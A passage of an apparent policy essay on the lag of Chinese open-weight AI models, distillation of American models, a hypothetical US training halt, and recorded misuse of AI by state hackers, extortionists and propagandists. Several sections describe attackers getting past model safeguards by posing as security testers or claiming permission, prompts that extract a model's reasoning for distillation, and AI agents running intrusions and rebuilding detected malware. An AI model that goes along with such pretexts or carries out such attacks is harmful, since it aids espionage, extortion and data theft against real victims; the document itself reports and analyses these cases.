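It is hard to say whether the gap is closing overall. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability shrank, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, compared models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. At those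 rates, open models would catch up in about a year. Epoch's figures show no sign of that, and I would not put much weight on extending Mozilla's trend so far.

### Far fewer chips

Chinese developers stay this close with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute, and cost $6.4 billion. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that it is one of China's largest data centres but has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that China's plentiful, cheap electricity can't make up for its lack of chips and memory.

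A single site is a poor measure of a country's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind.

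### Two effects of falling costs

Part of the explanation is that training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. Under the access effect, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, a fixed budget buys more performance each year. DeepSeek is an example of the performance effect. Between March and December 2025, the compute behind its main model rose by only about a quarter, by Epoch AI's estimates, but the model's score rose by eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

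Leaders benefit from the performance effect too, and they have raised their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. So leaders tend to reach new abilities first, while older abilities spread to everyone else. But Pilz and colleagues note that followers can catch up completely on tasks where extra performance stops being useful.

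The performance effect matters most for the fear that China will overtake the United States, while the access effect matters most for the fear of criminals, who only need a model good enough for their purposes.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls r-fold each year. After t years it costs $1 billion/r^t, so an actor with $10 million can afford it after ln(100)/ln(r) years:

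| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Assumed | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Assumed | 4.2 years |
| 3.6-fold | Chip prices and image-recognition methods, up to about 2022 | 3.6 years |
| 3.7-fold | Price of using a GPT-4-level model, past three years | 3.5 years |
| 13-fold | Implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate for China | 1.8 years |

The 3.6 figure combines two trends that Pilz and colleagues report: computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months. The 3.7 figure comes from a 50-fold price fall reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. It measures the cost of running a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one.

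For the last row, *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's view that a 16-fold compute advantage would give American developers a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers didn't distil their models. For a 16-fold difference to disappear in 13 months, costs must fall about 13-fold a year. That is much faster than the older trends, under which China would be more than two years behind. It is also the least reliable rate in the table, because it rests on a single estimate of what would happen without copying.

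Even at the fastest rate, an actor with $10 million has to wait almost two years before it can build a model that it could probably download within months if someone publishes the weights.

### Could North Korea, Iran or a gang train one?

Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 have similar scores on Epoch AI's index but took very different amounts of compute to train. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 calculations for Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it labels that figure speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times fewer, for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026.

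If chips run at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, training Grok 4 would occupy the whole Horinger site for four months. North Korea or Iran would struggle to build a similar site. Huawei took almost three years to clear the land and build this one, and Epoch could follow the work by satellite. Huawei also has few chips to spare, since all the chips it makes this year will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships.

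Training Kimi K2.5 would take four months on about 1,000 H100-equivalents. These would cost about $80 million at Horinger's prices and draw some two megawatts, which is little enough to hide in an ordinary building. Either state could conceivably smuggle in that many chips. But the $80 million excludes experiments, failed runs, data and salaries, which probably cost far more than the final run. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised about $2 billion and DeepSeek over $7 billion. A state that succeeded would have a model about as good as K2.5, which it could have downloaded for free. The project would make no sense for a criminal group.

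Running a large model is also an obstacle, though a smaller one. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. A state could assemble that many chips, and a gang could rent them. Someone with a single chip can only run a much weaker model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. A lone hacker at home therefore lags the frontier by more than the headline figures.

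### A lag measured while the leaders are running

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead. This treats the lag as the time leaders could pause before followers caught up. But although K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, that gap doesn't show how long Moonshot would have needed on its own. Every estimate here comes from a period when leaders kept releasing models for followers to study, copy and compete with. With a four-month lag, China would draw level four months into an American halt only if its developers kept up their present speed with nobody ahead of them.

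## Would followers slow down if the leaders stopped?

Whether Chinese developers would keep their pace during an American halt depends on where their progress comes from. Some comes from their own researchers, data and chips. The rest comes from distilling American models, using American chips, following published American methods, doing research with American models and possibly stealing secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this reliance on American work "drafting", after the cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy.

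But Chinese developers could still use American models and chips if American companies stopped training. There would be no new, stronger models to distil, though the existing ones would stay on sale. American chips would keep reaching China unless governments prevented it. The companies that stopped would need fewer chips for training, so more might be available to rent.

### What distillation supplies

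In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. MiniMax accounted for most of the rest.

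That was in February. By September Anthropic was accusing at least seven Chinese companies, and the numbers were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and 23 million to Moonshot. Alibaba's operators allegedly attached a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on that reasoning. Training on the reasoning teaches a model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

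Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and its count of exchanges doesn't show what anyone learned from them. But the accusations have some support from the US government. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically mining American models since 2024.

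The amounts are large enough to be useful for training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total about 26 billion tokens.

In one distillation experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from R1, its most powerful model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a student model usually remains worse than its teacher. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A developer also needs enough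 compute to train the student, and probably has to do much of the expensive trial-and-error training, called reinforcement learning, on its own. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer manage with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

### Where did Kimi K3 come from?

The argument about distillation became heated when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that American officials accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, called this stealing. Several AI experts replied that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

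A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. scaling01 counts 37 days from Fable 5's launch to K3's. Either period is very short for training a model of K3's size from scratch, which is a good reply to the charge that K3 is a copy of Fable 5. But a developer can distil another company's model late in training, once its own basic model exists, and Anthropic says Moonshot had been using older Claude models since at least February. The timing is therefore only weak evidence against the charge that Claude contributed a lot to K3.

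Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In the same article, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credits a small and very talented team and says Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. Even if all of this is true, distillation could still have supplied, say, half of the improvement.

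People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

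Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a fairly steady few months. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that this pattern fits a cycle of copying and releasing better than it fits independent invention. But we would also expect a steady lag if China had a steady disadvantage in compute, the explanation Epoch AI leans towards, so the steadiness is little evidence for either cause.

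### Chips, methods and stolen secrets

American chips may matter as much as American models. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Some are bought legally and some are smuggled, but renting is the biggest channel. In 2025, four Chinese engineers who had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia flew there with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. China's access to these chips doesn't depend on whether American companies are training new models.

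Developers quickly copy methods that have been published, even partly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less compute. The release helped them partly by showing that the approach worked. OpenAI may also have influenced DeepSeek's choice of field. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT.

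Followers also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which suppliers sell more widely for much less some months later. During a halt, followers could still buy the existing ones at a discount, but eventually they would have to commission new ones themselves.

Followers also use American models in their research. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training infrastructure and to study model architecture. A halt on training would not end this help, since Claude would still be available. Espionage is the hardest channel to assess because nobody has a good estimate of how much it contributes. A company that stopped training would still have unpublished methods, and perhaps unreleased models, that spies could steal for some time.

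### Home-grown work, and borrowing by Americans

Chinese developers have plenty of ability of their own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, although many of them work in the United States. DeepSeek has invented techniques that save a lot of compute. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that developers short of chips will out-invent those with more, because testing new ideas also takes compute. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, not for final training runs.

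Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that stopping distillation of American models would hurt China's big technology firms much less than it would hurt independent start-ups, because the big firms can draw on data from their own services. It based this partly on the fact that Anthropic had not caught any of the big firms distilling. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, the largest of them, of doing so, which weakens the argument considerably.

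Prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. *Open Models are the United Front of AI* (FuneralAI) recounts that when the US government considered restricting such models after K3's release, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open models.

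American researchers also borrow from Chinese developers. In The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, two students describe a Stanford course that allowed only Alibaba's Qwen models in final projects, and report that researchers at leading American laboratories were following Chinese papers closely. Most of this borrowing involves cheap models and efficient methods rather than the most advanced abilities, so it doesn't make the two sides equal. But it would help a leader that stopped and later resumed, because the leader could copy whatever Chinese developers had found in the meantime, as long as they kept publishing their methods and weights.

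### What happened when supplies shrank

No leader has halted, but American companies have recently made distillation much harder, which gives us something like a natural experiment. In August 2026 they found a flaw that exposed their models' hidden reasoning and took steps to fix it. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

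There are signs that the safeguards slowed Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that they slowed Moonshot and were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that blocked distillation and scarcer chips together could widen the Chinese lag to about nine months, up from between three and six.

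The experiment is messy. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so two supplies shrank at nearly the same time. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out after the first blocks and lagged less at release than K3 had, though Moonshot may have collected much of the training data before the blocks. The size of the effect won't be clear until another generation of Chinese models is out.

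When data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta. If Anthropic alone stopped training, Chinese developers could presumably switch to other companies' models in the same way without losing much. The supply of new models to copy would end only if all the leading American developers stopped, or if the United States as a country did.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, gave up distillation by choice. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This looks like a cleaner test because ByteDance kept its chips and staff. But we know Zhang's remarks only through the press, and AI Under Heaven notes that the company had already banned distillation of closed models in 2023, so it is unclear how much changed in 2026.

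Losing chips would probably do more damage than losing distillation, but more slowly. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. This comes from one unnamed person's account of an internal forecast, and Moonshot is unusually exposed because it prefers to rent compute abroad. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Chan says that blocking distillation soon affects post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, while losing compute affects the huge first stage of training behind each new flagship. A halt by American developers would resemble blocking distillation. It would resemble a loss of compute only if governments also restricted chips.

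Beijing can also slow Chinese developers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out rules for generative AI.

### Putting a number on the dependent share

The most careful estimate of how much distillation shortens a lead comes from the Institute for Progress, and ChinaTalk explains its method. The institute first used the past relationship between compute and capability to estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage would give a 13-month lead without distillation. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation cancels half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

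We can check this estimate against the others. If a 16-fold difference in compute is worth 13 months, a fourfold difference is worth 6.5, since 4 × 4 = 16. On this estimate, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times the chips would. This is close to Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, but Epoch also relied on the R1 experiments, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

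The estimate's weak point is the 13-month figure, which assumes that Chinese developers turn compute into capability about as well as American ones do. If they do it better, they would be less than 13 months behind without copying, and the institute is crediting distillation with some gains that came from their own engineering. But the estimate covers only distillation, so ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

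Shortly after K3's release, Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, posted a rough estimate of what lay behind the model's abilities. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI development alone, cites the estimate as a reason to think that slowing American models would also slow open models elsewhere. The essay calls this conclusion speculation and doesn't claim to know how confident Leech was in the estimate.

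Anthropic's *2028* (2026) implies that followers depend more heavily on the leaders. It attributes China's closeness to talent, gaps in export controls and distillation, and suggests that closing those gaps and preventing distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If Chinese developers owe half their closeness to copying, they would slow down when the leaders did, so democracies would have more time than their current lead.

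### How long catching up would take

Suppose the leaders halt when a follower is L months behind, and the follower then advances at a fraction f of its earlier speed. It draws level after L/f months:

| Follower's speed after the halt | Six months behind | Nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half | 12 months | 18 months |
| A quarter | 24 months | 36 months |

Leaders keep some of their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's average lag of seven. The nine-month column uses that total.

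The Institute for Progress's figures suggest using the row for half speed. A developer that has never copied and is 13 months behind would reach the leaders' level 13 months after they stopped, if its own resources kept growing as before. The actual followers start only 6.5 months behind, because they keep what they have already copied. If they also take 13 months to reach that level, they are moving at half speed.

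Followers could keep distilling the leaders' existing models, which would speed them up at first but help less as they caught up. They could fall well below half their pre-halt speed if they lost access to American chips or new American methods. If all the American leaders halted and chip restrictions didn't tighten, it seems most likely that followers would move at between half and full speed. At half speed, a follower that started six months behind would still be three months behind at the end of a six-month halt.

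### Going past the halted frontier

Copying can bring a follower close to the leaders' level but not much further, because the leaders' models have no further abilities to copy. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up (inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods and using their models) and considers only the first a way to overtake. Zhang gave the same reason at ByteDance, saying that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to "truly surpass" the American models.

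If the leaders stopped, a developer with its own researchers and chips would keep advancing. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier who can surf in a speedboat's wake but never overtakes it, but the comparison fails here because a water-skier sinks when the boat stops. Past the halted frontier, the developer would have to do its own trial and error, which now takes more than half of American companies' compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that making another 6.5 months of progress at the old American pace would take four times as much compute, or equally large gains in efficiency. That would be slow and expensive, but we have no reason to think it impossible.

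Followers might find it much easier to keep advancing if the halted models were good enough to do AI research. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is approaching the point where it could speed up its own development. A follower that copied such a model could use it to help develop the next one. Researchers at Chinese laboratories suspect that this would also require sophisticated infrastructure that distillers lack. If CNAS is right, a halt before models reach that point would leave followers with far less to build on than a halt just afterwards.

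To overtake the United States, as some fear, China would therefore have to do the part of the work where copying helps least. But for criminals to get advanced AI, a follower would only need to match the halted models and publish its model's weights.

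## Where hostile states, criminals and hackers get their AI now

Many criminals and hackers already have capable AI. In the cases that AI developers and security companies reported in 2025 and 2026, most attackers used either a leading developer's service or an open-weight model. Those who used a service often did so under a false identity or with somebody else's login, and the open-weight model was most often one of DeepSeek's. None of the reports describes an attacker who ran a model from stolen weights or built a capable model.

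| Route | Recorded use | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' services | Espionage, data theft, extortion, propaganda | The developer |
| Open-weight model on its maker's own service | Hacking | The maker, if it looks for abuse |
| Open-weight model, downloaded | Probably hacking, but seldom confirmed | Nobody |
| Stolen weights | No known case | Nobody |
| Home-built model | No capable one known | Nobody |

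Companies that release open-weight models for download usually also sell access to them over the internet. They can monitor the customers who use that service, just as OpenAI can monitor people who use ChatGPT.

### Spies and extortionists on Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious activity on Claude, which it later attributed with "high confidence" to a group working for the Chinese state, as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work on its own, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into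 a few of them. They went to the trouble of deceiving an American service even though China has capable AI developers of its own.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that criminals, lone activists and other states' spies were working in much the same way. A Russian espionage group used Claude in nearly every part of its operations, mostly against Ukrainian and other European governments. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any program the products detected. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

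Anthropic also found criminals using Claude for extortion. It suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. One of them, a French speaker, searched 1.8 million phone apps for login details that developers had left in the code. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. They also broke into a company that supplies software to businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one breach, they were stealing data in bulk only hours after first getting in.

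ShinyHunters became extortionists without AI, and Anthropic writes that none of the hacking operations it describes relied on a wholly new technique. Claude did work that used to require a team, such as finding a way into systems, writing tools and sorting through stolen data. These cases don't show how much less the criminals would have stolen without Claude. Measuring that would require controlled tests.

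### Stolen access instead of stolen models

During several break-ins, the ShinyHunters group stole the victims' API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI service. The group used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief with such a key uses AI at the victim's expense, and the activity appears to come from the victim.

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the activist's list suffered a break-in, and one campaign platform lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then set up a hidden website where visitors could look up the targeted movement's supporters by name.

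A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from a company that supplies AI tools, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen different attempts failed. The model would not have existed if Anthropic had already stopped training new ones.

### North Korea

North Korean groups have used leading developers' services for work they were already doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes North Koreans using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities. The reported harm was fraud, with wages going to a government under sanctions. Another group used Google's Gemini to profile valuable targets before approaching them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

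Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the most technical case. A North Korean group called APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google's researchers think this gave the group a larger stock of working attacks than it could practically have managed without AI. They don't name any victims.

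A rogue state can already get help from frontier developers' AI, but the help in these cases was with fraud, spying and known software flaws. These cases are little evidence that it will gain a strategic weapon.

### Russian and Iranian propaganda

In October 2026 OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts belonging to two influence campaigns (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian campaign ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These recruits produced most of the published research themselves, while the Russians used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings.

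Some of the false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact five out of six, its first rating that high, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI also had a record of internal reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT and that referred to the fake organisation. Those reports aren't entirely reliable, because the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

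The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The articles became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026). The campaign's social media comments drew very little response.

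OpenAI does not sell access in Russia, and both groups hid their locations with VPNs. The Russian campaign also appears to be linked to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's propaganda arm. Anthropic tied the same organisation to a man who used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude refused when he asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic found his account only after a tip from investigators who track Wagner.

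AI has helped propagandists produce material more than it has helped them spread it. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which had hardly any readers. OpenAI likewise said that the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

### Hackers on open-weight models

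A lone Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, made the most closely documented use of an open-weight model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered records of a May 2026 attack. The hacker used the messaging app Telegram to send instructions to DeepSeek, which ran inside a free program that let it search the internet and run code.

DeepSeek chose a known software flaw, looked for vulnerable computers and tried to break in. When that failed, it looked through ten families of products for a better flaw. A search turned up 25,209 possible targets in China. DeepSeek checked a sample of about 100 and found three running a vulnerable version. It failed to get into any of them, because the attack needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. The hacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running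 commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 found all this because the AI, while carrying out one of the hacker's instructions, opened a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the attack tools, target lists and logs to the internet.

The hacker was using DeepSeek's own online service, not a downloaded copy of the weights, so the company could have seen the requests and closed the account. The weakness in this case was how DeepSeek policed its service, which keeping the weights secret would not have fixed.

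A much larger campaign began on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a group linked to China that mainly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. ARTEX is a harness, software that gives a model tools and divides a break-in among several AI agents. A human operator directed the agents, which at times issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard.

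In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including several foreign ministries, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike estimates that about 140 of the attacks succeeded, though it has only moderate confidence in some. It confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in at only nine organisations. That is still far better than the Zhuhai hacker's AI managed, but a state-linked team with a better harness could probably get more out of the same model.

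Other Chinese state-linked groups also favour DeepSeek. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. Attackers don't necessarily use the best downloadable model. TeamT5 had not seen anyone use Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3, and its researchers believe K3 costs too much for hackers to run.

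### Stolen weights and home-built models

Google (2026) said in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the most capable state-backed hacking groups, but had seen frequent attempts by private companies to distil Gemini. The absence of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a spy who stole a model's weights would try to keep the theft secret. Hackers are certainly interested in AI companies' secrets. The Washington Times (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had linked China to more than 58% of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies, many of them in search of AI technology.

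Criminals do advertise AI models of their own. Sellers presented one of these, Xanthorox, as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial services whose safeguards the sellers had got around. This fits the high cost of training, which makes it cheaper for a criminal who wants a model without restrictions to disguise someone else's than to train a new one.

### Do attackers switch when a developer shuts them out?

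The Zhuhai hacker had also set up American models. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The hacker used Claude only to test the connection. Unit 42 thinks the American companies' controls probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek, but it also found signs that the hacker had used OpenAI's Codex while preparing some of the successful attacks. The chat logs are missing, so the American tools may have contributed more than the surviving records show.

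Strict safeguards seem to push some attackers towards open-weight models. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says that Chinese hackers want Western models but find it takes much more effort to get around their safeguards. OpenAI (2025) reported that users of some accounts it banned had asked about automating their work with DeepSeek.

Others still use both leading developers' models and free ones. CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that had used Claude and DeepSeek between May and August 2026, and had used Claude more, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story. They often got past the safeguards by claiming that they had permission to test their targets' security. One of the groups broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. The groups evidently still found a leading developer's model worth the effort, even though a free alternative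 existed.

Attackers can also respond to a ban by opening another account. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Chinese groups trying out software that registers premium accounts automatically, or combines many accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind one connection. Closing one account does little to disrupt an attacker who uses such software.

Harnesses make it easy to change models as well as accounts. ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many others, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, and both state hackers and extortion gangs have used it. Microsoft says Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that used ARTEX, sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

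None of these sources gives the yearly share of attackers using open-weight models, so they can't show whether attackers overall are moving to them. The supply of capable open-weight models may also be shrinking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, after Beijing proposed an export ban on AI capable of serious cyberattacks, Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced hacking abilities and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. But hackers can keep using the older DeepSeek models, which nobody can withdraw.

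### What the reports miss

Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use Claude and ChatGPT, but no developer can see how people use a model on their own computer. So the reports overstate the leaders' share of misuse. Suppose equal numbers of attackers use the leaders' services and downloaded models. If the leaders catch half of the attackers on their services, and investigators find one in 20 of the others, the reports will contain ten cases on the leaders' services for every case on a downloaded model.

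Security firms investigating from the victim's side may be unable to tell which AI model an attacker used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. The researchers were highly confident that AI had helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They believed the model wasn't Gemini but could not identify it.

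Investigators learn most when attackers are careless. The four groups that used Claude and DeepSeek had left their servers open to the internet, much as the Zhuhai hacker's AI did. The Taiwanese firm CyCraft discovered a company selling hacking tools because someone had left thousands of the company's screenshots on a public drive. The screenshots showed that the company had asked ChatGPT for help during an attack on a Western think tank. This evidence presumably misses careful attackers, especially those who run a model on their own machines.

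Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so a developer that catches an attacker may see only part of the operation.

### What a halt would change

After a halt on training, attackers would still have every model used in these cases. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. The other cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Together with TeamT5's finding about Kimi K3, this suggests that most attackers use models somewhat less capable than the best available. But Fable and Mythos were new and had stronger safeguards, so the gap may not last.

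These cases count against the premise that leading developers reduce the harm by continuing, because those developers also supply attackers. They can ban the attackers they find and warn victims and the authorities, which nobody can do when attackers use a downloaded model. But the activist had access for a month, and the extortionists used stolen keys for three weeks, long enough to do a lot of damage.

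A unilateral halt could still make attackers harder to catch. As long as the leading developers' models are better than open-weight ones, some attackers will use them despite being monitored. Once open-weight models match the halted ones, those attackers have less reason to risk detection. Many would switch to open-weight models even without a halt, as soon as those were good enough for their purposes.

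### The cases against the totals

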